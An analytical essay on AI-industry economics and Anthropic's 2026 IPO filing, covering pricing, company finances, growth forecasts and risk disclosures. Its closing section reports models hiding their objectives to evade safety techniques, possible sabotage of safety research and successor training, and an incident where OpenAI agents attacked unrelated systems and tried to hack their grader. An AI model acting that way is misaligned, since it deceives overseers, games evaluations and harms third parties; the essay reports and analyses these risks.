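Developers have responded to these prices. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens in one week in September, compared with 21.8 trillion for American models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warned that American companies' best models could become "expensive niche products".

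OpenRouter's figures overstate the Chinese lead, because most large companies buy Claude and GPT directly or through the big cloud providers. Rhodium put the combined annualized revenue of seven Chinese AI companies at $10.7 billion, only about a tenth of the total for OpenAI and Anthropic. Many customers still pay much more for the strongest models.

#### Why the developers of open models earn so little

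Open-weight models put even more financial pressure on their own developers. The Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and offered it on OpenRouter at half price. Other companies began selling access within hours. By 15 September, 26 competitors were selling the model, eight of them at lower prices than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter had fallen from 88% to 22%, and its daily volume had fallen by 70%, although total use of the model had risen by 17%. Zhang describes this case, which comes from an October report by Epoch AI, in *国内"AI六小龙"营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* ("Do China's 'six little AI dragons' earn only 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic?").

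The other sellers could undercut Zhipu because they had not paid to develop the model, and hosts usually pay the developer no licence fee. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

Some developers are trying to change this. Moonshot AI's licence for its Kimi K3 model requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. If such licences are legally enforceable, hosts will have to charge more, which would ease the pressure on Anthropic to keep its prices down.

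Low prices may also depend on investors' money. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell to −16 billion yuan in the first half of the year, from 170 billion a year earlier. If this funding ran out, Chinese companies could release fewer models or raise prices. But anyone could still sell the models already released at little more than the cost of running them.

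DeepSeek's margins suggest that some low prices can last. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of 70% to 80% on API sales of its V4 models because they are cheap to run. Rhodium's estimate for the whole company is lower, about 45%.

Companies with other sources of income can also accept a low profit on models, whereas Anthropic has no other large business to support it. Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Amazon can use AI to sell cloud services and advertising. In *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) reports that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026 and that Google's latest model, Neon, was gaining market share.

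### Results at other AI companies

The table gives each company's latest available figures, which cover different periods. The OpenAI revenue figure is calculated from Huxiu's statement that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's.

| Company | Revenue | Gross margin | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026 | about 85%, first half of 2026 | Operating loss of $0.57 billion, third quarter of 2026 |
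| OpenAI | about $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | about 30%, August to December 2025 | Operating loss of $13.5 billion, third quarter of 2026 |
| Zhipu | annualized $1.6 billion, August 2026 | about 26%, first half of 2026 | – |
| MiniMax | $53 million, first nine months of 2025 | about 18%, first half of 2026 | Loss of $512 million, first nine months of 2025 |

The gross margins are not strictly comparable. Rhodium estimated Anthropic's at about 65% in September, before the public filing. Counting the marketplaces' cut as a direct cost could explain most of the difference.

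#### OpenAI

OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in one quarter, more than Anthropic's operating losses over its entire history (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). In the first quarter, OpenAI had about $5.7 billion of revenue and an operating loss of about $1.22 per dollar of revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026). By the third quarter, the loss had risen to about $1.35 per dollar, even though revenue had grown by roughly 75%.

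In early December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. The newspaper's sources partly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

OpenAI also expected to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had planned at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It was struggling to complete a funding round even after cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last about three years at the 2027 rate.

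OpenAI's growth could resume after two flat months. Anthropic's sales also slowed sharply over the summer, then picked up after it released a better model. OpenAI told Fortune that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. It has more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users, and its advertising revenue has grown from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, but that is only about 6% of its total revenue and far too little to cover its losses.

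#### Zhipu and MiniMax

Both companies are listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts. Zhipu's annualized revenue grew more than twentyfold between January and August 2026. The gross margin of its API business rose from −0.4% in the first half of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch, to 24.6% in the first half of 2026, according to Zhang.

In 2025 nearly three-quarters of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, at a gross margin of about 49%. A year of rapid API growth reduced that share to 13.5%. Zhipu chose to shrink the installation business because delivery and maintenance costs limited the benefits of growth, but most of its sales now come from its API, which is less profitable.

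MiniMax's position is weaker. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* ("Moonshot and Zhipu earn less, so why do they cost more than OpenAI?", 2026) reports that MiniMax's research and development cost 2.5 times its revenue in the first half of 2026. Its gross margin was 17.9%, so it lost at least $2.32 per dollar of revenue before marketing and administration. MiniMax's 2025 loss in the table, which comes from *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, may include changes in the value of financing instruments, as Anthropic's does.

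MiniMax's consumer apps show that a large audience can bring in little profit. The apps had about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only 6% paid. Their gross margin was 4.7%, compared with 69.4% for the company's sales to developers and businesses.

#### xAI

xAI's annualized revenue was below $1 billion before it became part of SpaceX, according to You and Bye. SpaceX now earns far more by renting computers to Anthropic, a deal due to bring in about $37 billion a year from December 2026. This income could make SpaceX's AI business profitable even if its own model, Grok, loses money.

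### Earning back the investment

Anthropic's operating losses from the start of 2024 to September 2026 totaled about $12.3 billion. A few good quarters could cover that. Investors have put in much more, including about $202 billion in 2026 through two funding rounds, the public offering and the private sale alongside it. A 10% return on that money would be about $20 billion a year. Much of it was still unspent after the listing, so the return depends mainly on how Anthropic spends it.

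The technology blog dshr (2026) applies the test to the whole industry. It cites estimates that AI companies will need about $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to justify planned investment in data centres and equipment. If every adult in the United States paid $20 a month, that would raise only $68.5 billion a year. Businesses would have to provide most of the rest.

The target is demanding but not absurd. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. To reach the target, the market would have to grow tenfold by 2030, or about 78% a year for four years. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, but their growth has since slowed, and the same rate is much harder to sustain in a larger market.

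### Where the profits may go

#### AI companies, once spending slows

The cost of developing a model does not rise with the number of customers, so each customer has to cover a smaller share of it as the market grows. AI companies can therefore become profitable while still increasing their research spending, as long as it grows more slowly than sales.

No company can safely slow down alone, since customers may leave for a competitor with a better model. A technical limit that stopped all progress would solve that problem, but it would also give open-weight models time to catch up. If they are still only about half a year behind, the leaders would not have long to profit from their final models.

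The outlook is better for AI companies if models keep improving but only a few companies can afford to develop the best ones. Sevilla and colleagues point out that profits are often high in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, because customers have little choice. For such a market to last, development must remain too expensive for most competitors but affordable for the leaders.

#### Chip makers and cloud companies

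AI companies compete for computers as well as customers, so when computers are scarce, they bid up the price and the suppliers keep much of what customers pay for AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only three- to fourfold. Anthropic's expensive short-term computing in the third quarter and the fees it pays to cloud marketplaces both fit this account.

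The shortage of computing power may not last. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months, and a shortage can turn into a surplus if demand slows. Long contracts also protect AI companies from rising prices, and this protection helped Anthropic make its first operating profit.

Chip makers are better placed than cloud companies because they are paid when they sell the chips, while a cloud company has to earn back the purchase price over several years of renting them out. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. These companies could still make good profits from their data centres, but only if customers keep paying to use them.

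#### Users

If several companies sell models of similar quality, each has a reason to cut prices to win customers. Prices then fall towards the cost of answering requests, and none of them earns enough to cover the cost of developing the models. Customers receive most of the benefit, just as air travellers gained from cheap flights while many airlines made little money.

The market for GLM 5.3 Flash already works much like this, because 26 companies were selling exactly the same model, but the market for the best models does not. Anthropic charges several times as much as Chinese companies for a task and still has a high gross margin. But its prices are falling, and many customers can switch easily. Competition will probably eliminate most of the profit on routine tasks first, because older, cheaper models can do them well enough.

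#### Whoever automates most work

Many leaders of AI companies expect their systems to outperform people at almost all economically valuable work. The first company to build such a system could sell labour rather than software, in a market worth many trillions of dollars. Even a small profit margin on that revenue could earn the company more than it had spent on development.

AI companies might not have to sell their best models. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay written for a prize offered by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that they could use their models to start and run their own businesses and keep the profits, instead of charging other companies for tokens.

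This argument depends on both very capable AI and a lasting lead. If three companies could each automate most office work, they would compete on price, and employers and consumers would get much of the gain. One company could keep more of it if its models sped up its own research enough for it to pull well ahead of the others. The half-year lead over open-weight models in 2026 would not be enough unless a company could use that time to build businesses that its competitors could not easily copy.

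## The claim that AI will change the economy more than electricity did

According to Wang, Anthropic said in the leaked draft that it expects AI to transform the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. This is Reuters' paraphrase, so Anthropic's own wording may be more cautious.

Anthropic hedged in the public filing. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic writes that AI "could" speed up science, cure major diseases and "greatly increase economic growth rates", if people manage it well. The article also quotes a direct comparison between AI's harms and those of earlier technologies, in which Anthropic warns that AI may bring economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude". Nolan quotes a sentence in which Anthropic says it wants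 to "open new frontiers of discovery, and bring forth an age of miracles".

Anthropic ties these hopes to what it calls powerful AI, which would match or beat the best human experts in most professional and scientific fields and act on the physical world through robots and other devices. The historian Jill Lepore describes this definition in an essay that the Chinese news site Phoenix ran as *Anthropic上市与天堂的货币化* ("Anthropic's listing and the monetisation of paradise", 2026).

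Lepore compares the filing with a pamphlet that the engineer John Adolphus Etzler published in Pittsburgh in 1833. Etzler offered $20 shares in a scheme to create a paradise without labour within ten years, using the power of the sun, wind and sea. The passages that Lepore, Turner and Nolan quote from Anthropic's filing contain no date or growth rate, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to supply both.

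### The $30 trillion market

In August 2026, before the filing, The Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer.

Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, compares the figure with the $2.4 trillion of revenue that 191 listed American technology companies earned in the previous year. Anthropic's market would be more than twelve times as large. In Fried (2026), *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, the analyst Ben Bajarin estimates that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. Anthropic's market would be about 20 times that amount.

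Anthropic reached its $30 trillion market figure by counting spending on labour instead of software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, quotes the investor Alex Brunicki, who explains that if Claude does a job from start to finish, its market is the labour market for that job. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over half of it. A $30 trillion market is therefore about half of what workers earn worldwide.

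The method values the work at human wages, although customers would mostly switch to AI because it is cheaper. If AI did all $30 trillion of work at a tenth of the price, the revenue would be $3 trillion. The other $27 trillion would go to customers as savings, or to competitors' customers as lower prices.

Earlier companies made similar claims. Before its 2019 listing, Uber put its market at $6 trillion by counting the miles people travel in private cars and on public transport. Its 2024 revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's number as a mission statement and build their own forecasts, while small investors may take it literally.

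### What steam, electricity and computers added

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who developed the idea in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), identified three features of such technologies: many industries use them, they keep improving for a long time, and they lead their users to invent new things. AI plausibly has all three, but so did the earlier technologies, so having these features does not show how large AI's effect will be.

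Economists usually measure a technology's economic effect by its contribution to growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. They add the effect of giving workers more of the new equipment to the efficiency gains in the industries that make or use it. Nicholas Crafts did this for steam in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) and for electricity in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2002). David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel did it for computing in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). Their methods differ, so small gaps between the estimates for each technology mean little.

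| Technology | Country and period | Points added to yearly productivity growth | Time since the technology's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 31 to 61 years after James Watt's patent |
| Steam | Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.41 | 81 to 101 years |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1919 | about 0.4 | 17 to 37 years after Thomas Edison's first New York power station |
| Electricity | United States, 1919–1929 | about 1.0 | 37 to 47 years |
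| Computing | United States, 1974–1995 | 0.77 | 3 to 24 years after the first microprocessor |
| Computing | United States, 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 24 to 33 years |
| Computing | United States, 2004–2012 | 0.64 | 33 to 41 years |

Steam power spread slowly because early engines burned a lot of coal. In 1830 British industry still got about as much power from water as from steam. Better engines then made steam cheap enough for more factories, railways and ships.

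Paul David described a different delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. When owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the engine had been. They saved some fuel but kept the shafts, belts and cramped multi-storey buildings. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes meant replacing factories that still made money, so electric motors did not supply half of American factories' mechanical power until the early 1920s. David attributed about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in that decade to the spread of such motors.

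By these records, AI would have to add more than 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth for a decade to exceed the effect of electricity, as Anthropic claims it will, and more than 1.5 points to exceed the effect of computing at its peak. Either effect would be very large by the standards of economic policy. An extra point a year makes an economy about 10% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

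Exceeding the effect of industrialisation would be much harder. Industrialisation combined steam with many other inventions, and average world output per person has grown more than tenfold since 1820. An economy growing 10% a year would take 24 years to grow tenfold. Even China kept up roughly that pace for only about three decades, and it started far behind richer countries. Anthropic's comparison therefore combines three claims that differ greatly in difficulty.

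### Why AI could do more

Steam and electricity mostly replaced muscle, and computers took over calculation and record-keeping. AI can already write programs, draft contracts and analyse data, and such work accounts for a large part of wages in rich countries.

It can also do research, which matters more for growth over the long run. In the standard model, due to the economist Charles Jones, growth comes from new ideas, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The long-run growth rate is then:

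Growth in productivity = growth in research effort × a constant below 1

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, the output of ideas per researcher halved about every 13 years. Rich countries kept growing steadily largely because they kept adding researchers.

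The supply of human researchers depends on population and education and cannot grow fast forever, whereas the supply of AI systems that do research depends on computers. If productivity grows a third as fast as research effort, then 4% annual growth in effort yields productivity growth of about 1.3%. If AI let effective research effort grow 30% a year, productivity would grow 10%. Turner quotes Anthropic's statement that it has begun to make biological discoveries with Claude, including a molecular machine that might one day be used to edit genes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a business plan based on AI that improves AI.

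Investment creates another feedback loop. Suppose the world's AI workers run on $1 trillion of computers and earn $400 billion a year after running costs and replacements. If their owners spend $300 billion on more computers, the AI workforce grows 30% in a year. As long as there is enough useful work, its earnings also grow, leaving more to invest the next year. Investment can't expand a human workforce this quickly. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined such models in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and concluded that AI able to do nearly all human work could plausibly push economic growth to 30% a year or more, though they thought high confidence either way was unjustified.

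The word "nearly" matters because the models produce this kind of growth only if machines can replace people throughout the loop. Otherwise, they produce much more ordinary growth.

### Bottlenecks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that when a product needs several kinds of work, and one kind speeds up, the others still limit total output. The faster work also becomes cheaper, so its share of the economy shrinks. In agriculture, for example, farmers became vastly more productive, and food became a small part of what rich countries spend.

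Suppose AI takes over some of the work behind every product, instantly and at no cost, and people move to the work that remains. If *s* is the share of working time that AI takes over, output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level.

| Share of working time AI takes over | Rise in output per hour | Growth per year if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 43% | 1.8% |
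| 50% | 100% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 900% | 12.2% |

To match computing's best years for two decades, AI would have to take over about a quarter of all working time, which is demanding but imaginable. For growth above 10% a year, it would have to take over about nine-tenths, including a great deal of physical work. These estimates assume that AI works instantly and for free, which makes the required shares too low. They also assume that customers don't buy more of whatever becomes cheap and less of everything else, though they often can, and this makes the shares too high.

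Research has the same weak point. A model can propose a hundred drugs in an afternoon, but trials still take years. Lepore reports that Anthropic has a hardware standard that lets AI agents operate microscopes, liquid-handling machines and robot arms. An automated laboratory removes the wait for a technician, but cells grow no faster and doctors must watch patients for side effects for just as long.

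### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, turning it into usable products, and changing how people and organisations work. Only the first happens at the speed of AI research. Safety rules slow the spread further in hospitals, banks and power stations, where mistakes can do serious harm.

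Turner sometimes finds this persuasive but thinks the filing describes a different kind of technology, one that might cure ancient diseases or help governments build surveillance states. Both views can be right for a while, because a very capable technology could take twenty years to reach most workplaces.

Spending by large companies suggests that AI adoption is at an early stage. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter of 2026. Even if every dollar saved them five, their costs would fall by less than half a percent. Bajarin thinks the low share shows how much room there is to grow, though a sceptic could conclude that the most advanced customers have so far found only a little worth buying. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the leading companies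 design for only the top 15% of the global AI market.

AI has some advantages over the electric motor. A company can start using a new model without rebuilding its premises, and software spreads over networks that already exist. Reorganising the work is still slow, as it was for the factory owners David describes. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson add in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that companies first spend time on training and new procedures, which the statistics mostly do not count as investment. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises. This may be true of AI, but optimists can use the same argument to explain away any disappointing year, so it becomes less convincing the longer they have to rely on it.

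### Forecasts for the next ten years

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The calculation multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average saving there:

- Tasks that AI could do or help with: 19.9% of the economy
- Part of these that companies could profitably hand to AI within ten years: 23%
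- Share of the economy affected: 19.9% × 23% = 4.6%
- Saving in labour costs on those tasks: 27%
- Saving in total costs, since labour is a little over half of them: 14.4%
- Gain in productivity over ten years: 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That is less than 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu then cut the total to 0.53% because he expected AI to do worse on tasks where success is hard to define. These figures are for total factor productivity, which excludes gains from installing more equipment.

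Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, so the dispute is about his inputs. The 27% saving came from experiments with early chatbots on tasks such as writing and customer support, and the 23% figure came from a study of computer vision. Neither source could have captured the AI agents that, by 2026, were completing software jobs that take a skilled person a day. But more generous inputs alone do not support the electricity claim. If companies gave AI every exposed task and saved half the labour cost, productivity would rise by about 5% over ten years, or 0.5 percentage points a year. To match computing's peak effect on productivity growth, AI would need to affect about 40% of the economy and cut costs there by 40%. Acemoglu also left out new products and scientific discoveries, which are the main benefits Anthropic promises.

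Others have used similar methods with different inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got a median of 0.68 points in *AI and Growth* (2024), with a range from Acemoglu's number to 1.24. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would make American output 1.5% larger by 2035. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth over the decade after wide adoption.

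Anthropic made its own estimate in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) by having Claude read 100,000 conversations and judge how long each task would have taken without AI. Applied to the whole economy over ten years, the time savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The method ignores the time people spend checking the answers, and it relies on Claude to judge the value of its own help. In January 2026, Anthropic lowered the estimate to roughly 1 point after accounting for tasks that Claude fails at.

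| Forecast | Points added to yearly growth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.07 | Total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton | about 0.15 | Output |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.25–0.6 | Total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 (0.07–1.24) | Total factor productivity |
| Anthropic, revised | about 1 | Labour productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | about 1.5 | Labour productivity |
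| Anthropic, original | 1.8 | Labour productivity |

Anthropic's revised estimate roughly equals what electricity contributed in the 1920s. It covered only the models that existed when it was made, while the prospectus is about future models, so the two do not conflict. But the claim that AI will do more than electricity did depends on future improvement, above all in research, rather than on anything Anthropic had measured.

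### The evidence from 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That is fast for a rich country. Axios attributed the government's upward revision of the figure partly to business investment in AI. But building data centres counts as output whether or not anyone later does useful work with the computers inside.

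Productivity is the better test, and its growth looks ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This is near the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Between 2005 and 2019, productivity grew about 1.5% a year. If AI caused the entire difference, it would have added 0.6 percentage points, close to Aghion and Bunel's median, but other causes surely account for some of that.

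Labour's share of income has fallen, as we would expect from automation. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* in the International Business Times. The year was on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. But the share had been falling for decades before chatbots came into use, so AI can be at most one of several causes.

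William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate, proposed looking at both signs together in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If machines were about to replace human work across the economy, income should shift towards the machines' owners and productivity should grow faster. In 2026, income had shifted somewhat towards owners, but productivity growth had sped up only a little.

AI has spread furthest in programming, and a recent study suggests why the totals have barely moved. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the company later reversed no larger a share of them than before. But a code change is only a step towards a product, and developers with a target to meet may have submitted smaller changes.

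*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Under the bottleneck formula, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and every other task took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and agreeing on changes. AI can do some of these jobs too, so the gap between coding and releases may narrow. Raising downloads with better models is harder, because users have limited attention for new software.

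This evidence does not refute Anthropic's claim, because four years after the release of ChatGPT, AI is younger than electricity was in any row of the table above. But investors who accepted the claim in November 2026 were relying on a forecast, since no effect as large as electricity's had yet appeared in the economy.

### AI's gains and Anthropic's

Gruber thought even Reuters' opening sentence understated what Anthropic was asking investors to believe. In Gruber's view, the listing makes sense only if Anthropic alone, rather than AI as a field, will change the economy more than industrialisation and electricity did. A buyer would have to believe that the company is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence, because it could not be worth the price as one of several strong competitors.

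Gruber is right to separate the two claims. The internet changed the economy roughly as much as its promoters said, but many of them still lost their investors' money. Nolan recalls that in October 1999 a group of 199 internet stocks was worth $450 billion and had combined sales of $21 billion. Fried makes the same distinction about Anthropic, whose shareholders are betting both that AI will do what its promoters say and that customers will keep paying a premium for Claude as cheaper models improve.

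Nordhaus found in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers received nearly all the benefit. The 2.2% counts only profit above a normal return on investment, so the revenue figures in the table depend on a further assumption that such profit equals 25% of sales, which is high for most industries.

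| Rise in world output from AI | Extra output per year | Profit innovators keep at 2.2% | Revenue at a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $26 billion | about $106 billion |
| 7% | $8.4 trillion | $185 billion | about $740 billion |
| 25% | $30 trillion | $660 billion | $2.6 trillion |
| 100% | $120 trillion | $2.6 trillion | about $10.6 trillion |

In the third row, AI adds as much to yearly output as the whole market that Anthropic reportedly described. Innovators would then have $2.6 trillion of revenue, less than a tenth of that market. Chip makers, cloud companies, all the AI companies and the businesses that build products on their models would have to share it.

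Anthropic reportedly aims for almost $200 billion of annual sales by the end of the decade. At a 25% margin, that would be $50 billion of above-normal profit. If this were a fifth of the profit kept by all AI innovators, the total would be $250 billion. If innovators keep 2.2% of what AI adds to world output, AI would have to add $11.4 trillion a year, a rise of 9.5%. Electricity at its peak contribution would take about ten years to raise output that much, and Anthropic would need AI to do it within four or five.

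A thinner margin makes the target easier to reach but less valuable to shareholders. If above-normal profit were 10% of sales, the same $200 billion would require world output to rise by only about 3.8%. This weakens Gruber's all-or-nothing argument, at least about sales. Anthropic could reach its target without a superintelligence, as one of several successful companies, if AI were a respectable general-purpose technology that spread unusually fast.

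Nordhaus's share is also an average over the whole life of many innovations. Innovators keep more in the early years, before others catch up, and a few companies have kept far more than 2.2% for a long time. Anthropic might too, if only two or three companies could afford to build the best models. So far it has not earned the kind of profit that Nordhaus counted, since it made an operating loss over the first half of 2026 as a whole.

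## The warnings about AI risk and the freedom to slow down

Dent (2026) reports in *Anthropic lost $8 billion last year* that Anthropic warned in the leaked draft that its AI could destroy humanity. Anthropic kept the warning in the public filing. Nolan (2026) quotes the filing in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, including the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and Anthropic's acknowledgement that people inside the company share the concern.

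Many of the warnings are about models that do things nobody asked for. Anthropic writes that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives. This could make it harder to measure alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. The problem also affects Anthropic's own work, because Claude writes much of its code and does some of its safety research. A misaligned model could spoil the research meant to detect it, or introduce flaws into the training of its successor.

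Anthropic also warns that people could misuse its models to write malware, run phishing campaigns and attack infrastructure, and that misuse in biology could do even more harm. The damage from one catastrophe might be more than the entire insurance industry could cover, and Anthropic would then have to pay from its own assets. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so the victims would bear any losses beyond those assets.

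These warnings are part of a risk factors section that Nolan counted at about 94 pages, in a filing of roughly 300. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Length is a poor measure of danger, though, because the second-longest section in the chart, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider a major threat.

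### Are the warnings evidence of belief?

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the material factors that make the shares a risky investment. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important.

The section also protects the company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact or leaves out a necessary one, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that clearly warned of a danger has a better defence if that danger materialises. Congress gave listed companies extra protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded IPOs, so Anthropic had even more reason to be thorough.

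Companies therefore have much more to fear from leaving a risk out than from including a remote one. A statement that something "could" happen also gives no probability. Such wording alone is weak evidence that managers expect the event.

A statement that something has happened is stronger evidence than a warning that it might. Courts have sometimes found a warning misleading because it presented something that had already happened as a mere possibility. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a change from possibility to past event in Anthropic's filings. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a big acceleration in its AI development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened.

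The warning about extinction is unusual because it has almost no legal use, since nobody would be left to sue if it came true. Anthropic's leaders have also given similar warnings when securities law didn't require them to. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, which is better evidence of what he believes than anything in the prospectus.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. Lawyers have reason to add warnings that people selling shares have reason to soften, so the text is an unreliable guide to how worried Anthropic's managers are, and a better guide is what the company is willing to give up for safety.

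### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, about two weeks before the leak, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI progress. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

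Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders check the result, but he did not propose that they stop training models. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the speed of progress would have to wait for agreement among AI companies in democratic countries, with government help, and eventually for agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do the safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

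According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took the same position in the public filing, saying that it would accept the evaluators on its own but that the other steps had to apply to the whole industry. The company's safety policy similarly separates plans for Anthropic from stricter recommendations for all AI companies. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

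In Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up its own research, which makes slowing down look dangerous for the business. The original wording may be milder, since most technology companies warn investors that they could fall behind. If Anthropic means it literally, the company's survival depends on the activity that Amodei most wants to limit.

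### Do the computing bills make it harder to slow down?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Anthropic must make most of its computing payments whether or not it uses the capacity.
2. The payments will soon be larger than its current sales.
3. It needs new models to keep its sales growing.
4. If it slows down and its competitors don't, it will lose customers to them.

Slowing down could therefore leave Anthropic unable to pay its suppliers. The company would then have a strong reason to keep releasing models even when it thought a slower pace would be safer.

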